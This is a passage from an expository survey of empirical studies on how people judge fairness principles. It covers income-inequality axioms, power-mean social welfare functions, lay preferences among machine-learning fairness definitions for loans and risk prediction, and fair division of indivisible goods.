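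More time didn't change the answers much. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the beliefs problem to 44 economists and economics graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it, and more than half also chose 8 grapefruit for Jones. They explained that this gives both people the highest equal amount of vitamins. But the amounts are equal only if Jones's share is measured by Jones's beliefs and Smith's by Smith's, and those beliefs can't both be true. Even after weeks of reflection, these respondents relied on a doubtful comparison.

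### Comparing lists of incomes

Economists who measure inequality also start from axioms. The best known is the transfer principle, which goes back to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It holds that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the transfer doesn't simply reverse their positions. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested this and other axioms on 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. One question asked which of these two lists of incomes was more unequal:

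A = (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)

B = (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

List B is list A after the person with 7 has given 1 to the person with 4. B is more equal by the transfer principle, and the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, falls from 0.343 to 0.331. Only 35% of the students agreed that B was more equal, while 42% thought it was more unequal. Later in the questionnaire, Amiel and Cowell described this kind of transfer in words, and 60% agreed that it reduces inequality.

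They tested four other axioms in both forms:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every income by the same number leaves inequality unchanged.
- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to every income leaves inequality unchanged.
- Population replication: merging a society with an exact copy of itself leaves inequality unchanged.
- Decomposability: if one society is more unequal than another of the same size and total income, it remains so after each merges with the same third group.

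Jancewicz (2016), in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, sets out the original results beside those of a repeat with 132 Polish students. These are the percentages who agreed with each axiom:

| Axiom | Original, in numbers | Original, in words | Poland, in numbers | Poland, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | 35 | 60 | 38 | 55 |
| Scale invariance | 37 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
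| Translation invariance | 17 | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| Population replication | 58 | 66 | 51 | 60 |
| Decomposability | 57 | 40 | about 50 | 27 |

For scale and translation invariance, the figures include only people who followed the axiom in two questions, one about multiplying incomes and one about adding to them. The two axioms conflict, so they can't both be popular among people who answer consistently. A measure of inequality that satisfies either one will contradict the answers of most of the students.

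### Faulty axioms or misread questions

Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaire. 9% of students in the original sample and 24% in Poland said that neither doubling every income nor adding 5 to each would change inequality. That would make the lists (5, 8, 10), (10, 16, 20) and (10, 13, 15) equally unequal. Jancewicz interviewed some of the Polish students who had given puzzling answers and asked those who had given this one to rank all three lists together. Most then ranked them at different levels of inequality. Some had chosen "the same" because they didn't know the answer.

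Most of the interviewees also hadn't noticed that list B came from list A by a transfer. Some preferred A because its incomes are evenly spaced. When interviewees read about a transfer in words, they tended to imagine a rich person giving to a poor one. In the Polish sample, 23% agreed with the transfer principle in both forms. If the two answers had been unrelated, the figure would have been 21%, so the two questions hardly seem to measure the same opinion.

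However, many of the people who rejected the transfer had a coherent reason. The transfer leaves the poorest person's income at 1 but raises the next person's from 4 to 5, so the poorest person falls further behind. Schokkaert and Tarroux don't consider it irrational to reject the transfer for this reason. They also report that people almost universally approve of a transfer from the highest income on a list to the lowest, which suggests that the students' rejections weren't caused by trouble reading lists of numbers.

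*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) explains why the transfer principle isn't as obvious as it sounds. A transfer narrows the gap between the two people involved, but whether it makes the whole distribution more equal is a moral question. Amiel and Cowell similarly argued in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle* (1996) that the usual form of the principle may be inappropriate given how people perceive inequality.

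People can also change their minds if someone points out the conflict. Amiel and Cowell invited students to revise their numerical answers after reading the principle in words, but most of those whose answers differed didn't want to. They may have found it tiresome to look back, as Jancewicz's interviewees did. When she confronted her interviewees with the conflict, they reluctantly either gave up the principle or changed their numerical answer. One still thought the principle was fair "except in the case here".

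The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a later questionnaire, Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students which of two economic programmes would make a country better off, instead of which was more unequal. Support for the transfer principle was 47% when the question used numbers and 33% when it used words, the reverse of the earlier pattern. But the verbal question was hard to follow, because it described "person i" and "person j", whose incomes differed by "x units", and students had to work out that the second programme favoured the poorer person.

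The disagreement also persists when real money is at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment in which Traub and colleagues (2009) had students in Hannover rank income distributions that could determine other participants' payments. The rankings followed the transfer principle in about 62% of the relevant pairs. They followed the principle that higher incomes are better in about 83%, so most students seem to have understood the task. Misreading probably explains many individual answers, but is unlikely to explain why people accept transfers to the very poorest so much more readily than transfers in the middle of the distribution.

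### Learning a single exponent

A fixed formula can conflict with people's judgements, while a neural network such as PreferenceNet's scorer can learn almost any pattern, including mistakes. A middle course is to fix the general shape of the formula and learn one number from comparisons. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, do this with the power mean. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of the people affected, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, then

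M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how much the worse-off count. At p = 1, M is the weighted average, which is the utilitarian measure. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, M is instead Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the smallest utility, which maximin maximizes.

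The fruit problem shows how the exponent changes the verdict. With equal weights, the division that gives Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600 compares with the equal division as follows:

| Exponent p | M for 1,200 and 600 | M for 800 and 800 | Better division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 900 | 800 | 1,200 and 600 |
| 0 (Nash) | 849 | 800 | 1,200 and 600 |
| −1 | 800 | 800 | Tie |
| −2 | 759 | 800 | 800 and 800 |
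| Minus infinity (maximin) | 600 | 800 | 800 and 800 |

Someone who prefers the equal division therefore has an exponent below −1. Each further comparison can narrow the range of possible exponents. People make mistakes, so Pardeshi and colleagues also consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which an option's strength is proportional to the logarithm of M.

They chose power means because only these functions satisfy a certain set of axioms, which includes treating people symmetrically and ignoring the scale of the utilities. An exponent is also easy to inspect. A charity's board could debate whether an exponent of −2 gives too much weight to the worst-off, but it could hardly debate the thousands of numbers inside a neural network.

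They also prove how the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of people affected. If the designer knows the weights, the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from a thousand people to a million only about doubles it. If the designer must also learn the weights from the comparisons, the same increase multiplies the requirement by about 2,000. In either case, the requirement quadruples if a random quarter of the answers are wrong.

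These results describe how the number of comparisons needed grows, but the numbers that come with a guarantee are far too large for a survey. For two people with known weights, the formula gives about 1.6 million comparisons to be 95% sure that the learned exponent predicts answers with an accuracy within ten percentage points of the best exponent's. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer may be enough in practice. A more important limitation is that the guarantee only compares power means with each other. If no power mean fits people's judgements, more data will only lead to the least bad exponent.

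Pardeshi and colleagues tested their program on utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. They generated noisy comparisons from a power mean with an exponent of −1.62. With enough of these, the program predicted new comparisons well, but its estimates of the exponent varied more than in a test with a positive exponent. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest this is because changing a negative exponent affects the fit less. Since the simulated comparisons came from a power mean, the test couldn't show whether real people's judgements follow one.

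### Power means and real judgements

The answers to the fruit questions suggest that people often don't apply the same exponent to different problems. Suppose that the milligrams are utilities and that Jones and Smith have equal weight. Anyone who would rather give Jones 8 grapefruit than 9 in the original problem must have an exponent below about −6.8. Someone with such an exponent would also equalise the vitamins when Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams per fruit. Yet 82% chose 8 grapefruit in the original problem, and only 38% chose to equalise in the 9.1-milligram problem. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned them arbitrarily, so the groups are unlikely to have differed that much.

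In the tastes version, the most popular answer gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, which implies a different exponent, above about −0.6. A program that learned from the needs version would therefore do badly on the tastes version, and it could not detect from the utilities that the question had changed.

Power means also can't represent the common objection to transfers between middle incomes. If incomes serve as utilities and everyone has equal weight, every transfer that the transfer principle covers raises a power mean with an exponent below 1 and lowers one with an exponent above 1. No exponent fits a person who welcomes a transfer from an income of 13 to an income of 1 but objects to one from 7 to 4. To fit that person, the formula would have to depend on the gaps between people as well as each person's income.

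Economists have nevertheless fitted functions of this family to real choices. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2015), which Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, participants divided money between two other people, and giving more to the poorer one reduced the total. The median result corresponds to an exponent of about 0.17, between Nash welfare and utilitarianism. About a fifth of the participants had exponents below 0, so a single exponent for the whole group would hide their disagreement with the rest.

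The exponent can depend heavily on the question. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) surveyed a representative sample of Finns. One question was about taxing people with more than €3,300 a month to help those with less than €800, with some of the money lost along the way; in one version, only €25 of every €100 reached the poor. A majority rejected even the version with the smallest loss, which implies a median exponent above 0.5. Another question asked the same people to choose between two outcomes of a wage negotiation, and their answers imply a median below −2. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that people may favour whatever looks like the existing situation, or may think about effort and distrust the government when a question mentions tax. A rule learned from the tax question would be nearly utilitarian, while one learned from the wage question would give strong priority to the poor.

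Health questions can give more extreme results. When the people in worse health were also poorer, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2011) found inequality aversion equivalent to an exponent of −28, which is close to maximin. Robson and colleagues (2017) suspected that simple questionnaires make people look more egalitarian than they would be on reflection. They told participants more about what their choices implied, or showed them a video of characters arguing about the trade-off between total health and its distribution. Participants became less averse to inequality, but their answers still implied an exponent of about −9. The study was small, but it shows that a designer who wants considered judgements may need to give people arguments and a chance to reconsider.

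Most of these researchers used incomes or years of health in place of utilities. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) comes closer to the theory by using life satisfaction. Respondents judged how valuable it would be for society to raise someone's satisfaction by one unit, starting from each of seven levels between 3 and 9. The paper fits a function in which that value depends only on the starting level. If people also care why someone is dissatisfied, as they cared whether Smith's low figure came from his metabolism or his tastes, the function will not capture this.

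## Lay choices among fairness definitions for loans and risk predictions

The questions about fruit and incomes tested rules from economics. Computer scientists have asked the public similar questions about fairness definitions from their own field, using decisions about borrowers, criminal defendants and patients. In two of these studies, people favoured quite different definitions.

### Dividing $50,000 between two applicants

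Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, described a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants. The first of their three studies told participants only how likely each applicant was to repay. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions: an equal split, a division in proportion to the repayment rates, and giving everything to the better repayer. These decisions were meant to separate three definitions:

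- Individual fairness requires similar amounts for applicants with similar repayment rates. If the two applicants count as alike, it allows only the equal split.
- Meritocratic fairness requires that a worse applicant never get more than a better one. It allows all three decisions.
- Calibrated fairness requires amounts in proportion to merit. As Saxena and colleagues apply it, it allows only the proportional division.

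Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. The better repayer would get $25,000 under the equal split, $50,000 under the all-to-one decision, and these amounts under two versions of calibrated fairness:

| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Original form of calibrated fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 | $27,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 | $38,889 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 | $49,390 |
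| 100% and 20% | $41,667 | $50,000 |

The first study had 200 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and paid 20 cents each. They rated the proportional division above the equal split for every pair of rates except 55% and 50%, where the two divisions differ by only $1,190. They also rated it above the all-to-one decision for the two closer pairs of rates, but there was no significant difference for the two wider pairs. Saxena and colleagues show the average ratings in graphs and report which differences are statistically significant, so the direction of the preference is clearer than its size.

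In their review of 39 studies, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) describe a later experiment by Kasinidou and colleagues that reused the loan scenarios. Participants again favoured the proportional division.

This result supports calibrated fairness less than it seems to. The three definitions determine which decisions are allowed, not which is best, and all three can allow the proportional division (individual fairness does if the distance between applicants is suitably chosen). Someone who believes only that a worse applicant should never get more than a better one could still rate the proportional division highest. Some participants may also have liked it as a compromise, since it always lies between the other two options.

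Saxena and colleagues also simplified the definition. The original divides the money in proportion to how often each applicant would repay when the other doesn't. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, and independent repayments, these chances are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the better repayer gets 78% of the money. With rates of 100% and 20%, the better repayer gets everything, because the other applicant never repays when the first one fails to. Yet in the later studies, participants often rated giving all the money to the better repayer in this case below dividing it in proportion to the two repayment rates, so they seem to have preferred the simpler rule to the original definition.

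### Adding race and gender

Two further studies had 1,800 participants each. In one, both applicants were men, one Black and one white. In the other, both were white, one a man and one a woman. The proportional division again beat the equal split for every pair of rates except the closest. Other comparisons depended on who the better repayer was:

| Better repayer | Proportional rated above all-to-one | All-to-one rated above equal |
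|---|---|---|
| White | All four pairs of rates | None |
| Black | 55/50 and 70/40 | 90/10 and 100/20 |
| Man | All four pairs of rates | None |
| Woman | 55/50, 70/40 and 90/10 | 90/10 and 100/20 |

Participants were more willing to accept giving everything to the better repayer when that person belonged to a historically disadvantaged group. When the repayment rates were 70% and 40%, they preferred an equal split to giving the better repayer everything only if that person was white or a man. A result that is significant for one group but not for another doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the pattern is much the same for race and gender, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

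Saxena and colleagues read this as support for the principle of affirmative action. That is plausible, but no option gave more money to the applicant with the lower repayment rate, so the studies don't show whether people would support doing so. The results are a problem for all three definitions, which treat race and gender as irrelevant once the repayment rates are known. People gave different answers to questions with identical numbers, as they did in the questions about the needs and tastes of Jones and Smith.

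### Choosing the more discriminatory predictor

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied how people perceive group fairness. Participants saw ten imaginary people, with two computer programs' predictions and the actual outcome for each. They chose the program they considered more discriminatory and explained why. The programs predicted whether defendants would commit another crime in one scenario and whether patients were at risk of skin cancer in the other.

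The researchers wanted to know which of four fairness definitions best matched each person's choices. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, such as "will reoffend". Error parity compares how often the predictions about each group are wrong. False negative parity compares how often the program missed people in each group who did reoffend. False discovery parity compares how often the people it flagged in each group did not reoffend.

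These definitions can disagree even when both programs are equally accurate, as they were in every question. Suppose two of five women and four of five men reoffend, and each program is right about eight of the ten people:

| | First program, women | First program, men | Second program, women | Second program, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to reoffend | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
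| Wrong predictions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reoffenders missed | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Flagged people who didn't reoffend | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The second program is more discriminatory by demographic parity, because it flags every man but only 60% of the women. The first program is more discriminatory by false negative parity, because it misses half the male reoffenders but none of the female ones. The first is also more discriminatory by error parity, and the second by false discovery parity.

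### How the adaptive test works

Many of the 9,262 possible questions reveal little because the definitions agree on them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called EC² to choose each question based on the person's previous answers.

It starts by giving each of the four definitions a probability of 25%. Suppose that someone who holds a definition has an 80% chance of picking the program that is more discriminatory under it. If a participant says that the second program above is more discriminatory, demographic parity and false discovery parity rise to 40% each, and the other two fall to 10% each. A useful next question would compare two programs that the two leading definitions rank differently.

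The algorithm picks the question with the largest expected increase in the sum of the squares of the four probabilities. This sum is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. The question above raises it from 0.25 to 0.34, whichever answer the person gives. A question that sets one definition against the other three would raise it to 0.32 on average, and one on which all four agree would leave it unchanged.

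The actual method scores how unequally each program treats the groups under a given definition, instead of assuming a fixed 80%. It uses these scores in place of strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula, so answers should be more consistent when disparities are large. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify the definition, compared with at least 600 random ones.

### The success of demographic parity

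Srivastava and colleagues had expected most people to favour equal false negative or false positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. Instead, demographic parity won easily in both scenarios, each of which had 100 participants. These are the percentages matched to each definition with a probability above 80%:

| Scenario | Demographic parity | Error parity | False discovery parity | False negative parity | None |
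|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Skin cancer | 73 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The probability only compares each definition with the other three, so a match doesn't mean the definition fits a person's views well. But the procedure does not force a match. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with two other definitions and tested 50 new participants, it left about half unmatched in each scenario.

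Another possible explanation is that demographic parity is the easiest of the four definitions to check. It requires only counting the positive predictions for each group, whereas the others also require comparing predictions with actual outcomes. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people per scenario a menu that explained the definitions and showed how each group fared under them. In the crime scenario, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity. In the cancer scenario only 9 did, which the paper calls a majority although it is less than half. The drop from 73% is larger than chance would usually produce, even with so few people. Ease of counting may therefore explain part of the cancer result, but probably not much of the crime result.

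One participant raised the main difficulty with demographic parity in their feedback, asking, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" In the example above, a perfect program would flag 40% of the women and 80% of the men. It would violate demographic parity but satisfy the other three definitions.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two papers gave people different definitions to choose from. Saxena and colleagues tested rules for individuals, and their first study didn't mention groups, so nobody could have favoured demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues tested only rules for groups. Their imaginary people either reoffended or didn't, and there was no money to divide, so participants couldn't choose a proportional split.

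The tasks also differed, since one team asked how fair each decision was and the other asked which program was more discriminatory. The word "discriminatory" may lead people to compare groups, while seeing a pair of repayment rates encourages them to compare merit.

The same person could therefore agree with the majority in both studies. The two views conflict only when groups differ in merit. Suppose one group has five applicants with repayment rates of 80% and another has five with rates of 40%. Dividing $60,000 in proportion to repayment rates gives the first group $40,000 and the second $20,000, while treating the groups equally gives each $30,000. Neither team asked such a question, so their results don't show which principle people would give up.

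Other experiments suggest that the fairness definition people prefer depends heavily on the setting. Starke and colleagues report that when Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare pairs of algorithms for criminal justice, people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues found a similar pattern for crime after they removed demographic parity, with 32% of participants matching equal false positive rates and none matching equal accuracy. For skin cancer, 28% matched equal accuracy and 18% matched equal false positive rates.

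### Later evidence on equal treatment

More recent studies found less support for demographic parity. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, guided 26 people without AI expertise through an assessment of a credit-rating system. Participants chose which characteristics mattered, such as age or gender, then picked a fairness definition for each. None of their 128 choices was demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision stay the same if only that characteristic changes, was the most popular, with 31 choices. Another 28 choices were definitions that participants made up, mostly by combining existing ones. Of the 26 participants, 20 used different definitions for different characteristics.

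This was a small study of one setting, in which many participants thought the decision should depend on whether the applicant could repay. Its participants read about definitions and selected them, whereas Srivastava and colleagues inferred definitions from people's choices between programs. A person could reject demographic parity when it is described and still make choices that fit it.

A crowdsourcing study of job matching, *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), sorted participants into five clusters by the measures they preferred. Only one cluster tended to prioritise disparate impact, a measure closely related to demographic parity. Two clusters had no particular preference for fairness measures over other measures, so naming a single winning definition would hide differences between participants.

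In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants about equal accuracy in a cancer-prediction scenario. In one question, a program trained only on patients of race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on patients of race B was right 78%. Participants rated three possible final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

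When the separate programs were equally accurate, or participants didn't know their accuracy, they gave the highest ratings to systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the programs' accuracy differed by 10 points, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This is strange because 88% accuracy for both races is better for race B and no worse for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point and considered some gaps legitimate. Participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for race B, and so judged how realistic the system was as well as how fair.

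The preference for keeping the gap rather than having 88% for both was also fairly weak, and generally not statistically significant by the usual standard. Of the 380 people who began the survey, only 85 met the inclusion requirements, and most of these rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. The study suggests that people don't always want equality between groups, but it provides little evidence about the general public.

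### Do people understand the definitions?

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can apply a fairness rule after reading a plain explanation. The first study explained demographic parity to 147 people in the United States. In the hiring version, women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. One question was whether this rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified people. It doesn't, because women's share of the most qualified people may differ from their share of the applicants.

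Participants answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly on average. Seven of the nine had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get several right. People who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, while those who relied on their own ideas of fairness averaged 4.9. Some participants in the PreferenceNet survey that asked people to apply total variation fairness may likewise have answered according to their own views.

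A second study randomly assigned 349 people to one of four fairness rules and tested their understanding of it. The average score was 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that worked poorly. The hardest rule required that qualified men and qualified women be denied offers at equal rates. People scored 11 percentage points lower on it than on demographic parity. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. People's confidence in their understanding was unrelated to their scores, so asking whether they understand a rule is a poor substitute for testing them.

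People who understood the rules better also liked them slightly less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. In the second, the correlation between understanding a rule and liking it was only −0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see its trade-offs. However, the researchers didn't measure opinions before and after an explanation, so the studies don't show that understanding changes people's minds. Education or a generally more critical attitude could explain both the better understanding and the lower approval.

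Asking people to compare particular allocations avoids some of this difficulty, but the difficulty returns if a designer uses their answers to choose a formula and then asks the public to approve that formula.

### Politics, experience and self-interest

Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups in the crime scenario. Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, and of 82% of white participants and 72% of others. But the sample had only 100 people, about a fifth of them conservative, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

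In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked a different question of a larger sample, 329 people in the United States. Participants rated how fair it was for an algorithm that informs bail decisions to use each of eight pieces of information, including the current charge, juvenile offences and race. The average rating rose by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point across the whole political range. Age, gender, race and education had no significant relationship with the average rating.

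However, people with different political views ranked the eight items in nearly the same order. They mostly agreed on which information was fairer to use but disagreed about how fair it was. Comparisons between items would show only the agreement, but the disagreement matters if a designer has to decide which information is fair enough to use.

People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Only about 48 participants had this experience, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested many relationships, so the finding needs repeating. It also doesn't show that attending a hearing changed anyone's views.

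People's own interests can affect their judgements too. Starke and colleagues describe two studies in which people tended to consider an algorithm fairer when it gave them a good result. In one study, only less educated participants showed this effect. The participants in the loan and prediction studies had nothing at stake, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people who might be subject to the decisions could answer differently.

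### Can public opinion show that a definition is right?

Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it in the given context. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) objects that this argument relies on two unstated moral assumptions. The first is that people are good judges of fairness. If they are often unfair, a definition that matches their judgements will be unfair too. The second is that people share one idea of fairness, but they disagree sharply about policies such as affirmative action.

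The objection is right that the surveys alone can't prove which fairness rule is correct. A figure of 80% for demographic parity shows what people chose, but it doesn't give a reason to trust their choices. However, several reasons to consult the public don't require people to be infallible.

Legitimacy is one good reason to ask lay people which definition of fairness they prefer. Tong and colleagues argue that systems in courts, hospitals and schools need the trust of the people they affect, and that imposing a form of equality people consider unfair could undermine it. But people can accept a rule because they misunderstand it. Saha and colleagues worry that if the people who understand a rule least are also the least likely to object, serious problems may go uncorrected. Legitimacy therefore seems to require that people both understand and accept the rule.

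A related reply is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Cooper is sympathetic and suggests that the choice of definition should depend more on the community most affected. This is a reason to ask the people affected rather than workers on Mechanical Turk, who cannot consent on behalf of defendants or patients. Answering a survey also isn't consent unless people have some power to refuse the system. The people affected may disagree with each other too, since a bail algorithm matters both to defendants and to possible victims of crime.

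The most convincing reply is to treat opinion as evidence and weigh it against arguments and other evidence. Yaari and Bar-Hillel took this approach when they gave weight only to considered judgements. Saxena and colleagues also say that opinion polls alone shouldn't settle the choice of definition. On this view, a judgement counts for more if the person understood the question, thought about it and had no stake in the answer. A quick rating for 20 cents is weak evidence by this standard, though a consistent pattern across thousands of ratings can still help researchers notice something the definitions leave out.

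For example, race affected the loan ratings. All three definitions exclude race once repayment rates are known, but many participants seem to have thought it relevant. They may have been responding to past discrimination, which could have affected the applicants' repayment rates or their need for a loan. If so, designers can examine that argument and decide whether it justifies changing the definition. If the participants were relying on a stereotype, their ratings should count for little, even if many people agreed with them.

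## Judgements by people and language models on sharing indivisible goods

Siblings who inherit one house can't divide it as freely as a loan officer can divide $50,000. With indivisible goods, perfect fairness may be impossible, so theorists have defined weaker standards. Researchers have tested whether people regard these standards as fair and, more recently, have put the same questions to language models.

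### Strict and relaxed definitions

Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, gives an example with three people and four goods. With names added, these are the values they place on each good:

| | Lamp | Clock | Painting | Rug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 30 |
| Cara | 1 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 30 |

A bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Suppose Ann gets the lamp and the painting (worth 16 to her), Ben gets the rug (8) and Cara gets the clock (11). Five definitions give these verdicts:

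- Envy-freeness: nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The allocation fails, because Ann's share is worth 16 to Ben and 13 to Cara.
- Proportionality: each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value as they see it. A third of 30 is 10, so the allocation fails because of Ben.
- Maximin share: everyone gets at least what they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into n bundles and taking the worst one. Ben's best division is the lamp and clock (13), the painting (9) and the rug (8), so his maximin share is 8. Ann's is 10 and Cara's is 7, so the allocation passes.
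- Envy-freeness up to one good: removing a single good from the envied share would end the envy. Without the painting, Ann's share is worth 7 to Ben and 1 to Cara, so the allocation passes.
- Proportionality up to one good: anyone below 1/n would reach it with one more good. Any other good would take Ben past 10, so the allocation passes.

In this case an envy-free allocation exists. Ann gets the rug, Ben gets the lamp and clock, and Cara gets the painting, which they value at 10, 13 and 12 respectively. The allocation is also proportional, as every envy-free allocation must be, because anyone who values their own share at least as much as each of the others also values it at least as much as the average share.

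If two people want one house, neither strict standard can be met. It can also be impossible to give everyone their maximin share, though some allocation always gives everyone slightly more than three quarters of it. Each of the "up to one good" standards can always be met when values add up in this way, and a computer can quickly find an allocation that meets it.

Envy-freeness up to one good can be satisfied reliably, but it can still leave someone with nothing. Giving the house to either sibling satisfies it, because the other's envy would disappear if the house were removed. The sibling without a house may still consider this unfair. Hosseini describes an experiment in which people considered allocations fairer when the designer hid a few goods to prevent envy than when the allocation was only envy-free up to one good, although hiding goods doesn't improve anyone's share.

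### Envy and inequality in bargaining

Envy-freeness compares shares using only each person's own values, but people may instead care about who ends up better off. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, separated these two concerns by giving bargainers different values for the same goods.

In one example, three people receive goods worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, and 5 units of money are left over. Giving the money to the second person makes everyone's total 45, but the third person values the first person's good at 50 and so envies the first person. Giving the money to the third person removes the envy but makes the totals unequal, at 45, 40 and 50.

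In one experiment, 204 participants at the University of Bonn bargained by computer in pairs or groups of three. About 70% of the allocations they chose made the payoffs as equal as possible. Only 51% of the allocations chosen by pairs and 31% of those chosen by groups of three were envy-free.

Herreiner and Puppe compared two sets of two-person problems to see whether envy mattered. In the first set, the most equal allocation was also envy-free, and 66 of the 70 pairs that reached agreement chose it. In the second set, the most equal allocation left one person envious, but 62 of 70 still chose it, and four chose an envy-free but less equal alternative. Herreiner and Puppe report a significant difference (p = 0.04) and conclude that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion, which people use when equality and efficiency don't determine the choice. However, the result depends on those four pairs,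 and an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12.

The design also gave participants little reason for envy, because the goods were tokens they exchanged for money and nobody had to keep a less attractive bundle. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) explain such bargaining as a process in which people start from an equal division and then accept improvements that don't create too much inequality.

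Equality also seems to matter among allocations that are already envy-free. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 study by Gal and colleagues about housemates dividing rooms and rent. It reports that people found envy-free solutions significantly fairer if they also made the worst-off housemate as well off as possible.

A formula that uses only the final payoffs cannot express any of this. Herreiner and Puppe give an example in which two ways of sharing five goods both produce payoffs of 40, 52 and 52, but only one is envy-free. A power mean, like any other function of the payoffs, gives both the same score.

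### Four pirates and ten goods

Hosseini and colleagues tested the definitions on 150 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Mechanical Turk and paid a dollar each. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten goods, such as a diamond and a rum barrel, and saw a dollar value for each share. The values were random, so a good might be worth $49 to one pirate and $4 to another.

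The survey had five versions, with 30 participants in each. In the first, participants saw only their own share and its value to them, and answered whether they found it acceptable. In the others, they saw all four shares. Two of these versions also showed how the other pirates valued their own shares and the participant's. Of the four versions that showed all the shares, two asked whether the participant's own share was acceptable, and two asked whether the participant wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate.

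Everyone judged ten shares, two of each kind. The relaxed kinds included only shares that fell short of the corresponding strict standard from the participant's point of view. These are the percentages of shares that people accepted or chose to keep:

| Kind of share | Own share only, "acceptable?" | All shares, "acceptable?" | All shares, "swap?" | Others' values too, "acceptable?" | Others' values too, "swap?" |
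|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the total | 93 | – | – | – | – |
| Envy-free | – | 90 | 92 | 77 | 65 |
| Proportional | 85 | 97 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Proportional up to one good | 78 | 85 | 10 | 52 | 15 |
| Maximin share | 77 | 75 | 7 | 58 | 13 |
| Envy-free up to one good | – | 60 | 15 | 65 | 17 |
| Just below the maximin share | 13 | – | – | – | – |

When people saw only their own share, they accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of those that were proportional up to one good. The difference wasn't significant. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the relaxed standard may be the most useful in practice, since it can always be achieved.

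That is too optimistic, because each percentage comes from only 60 answers and the true difference could be as large as 20 points. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) pooled the answers from all five versions and found that people had accepted 66% of proportional shares and 48% of the relaxed ones, a significant difference.

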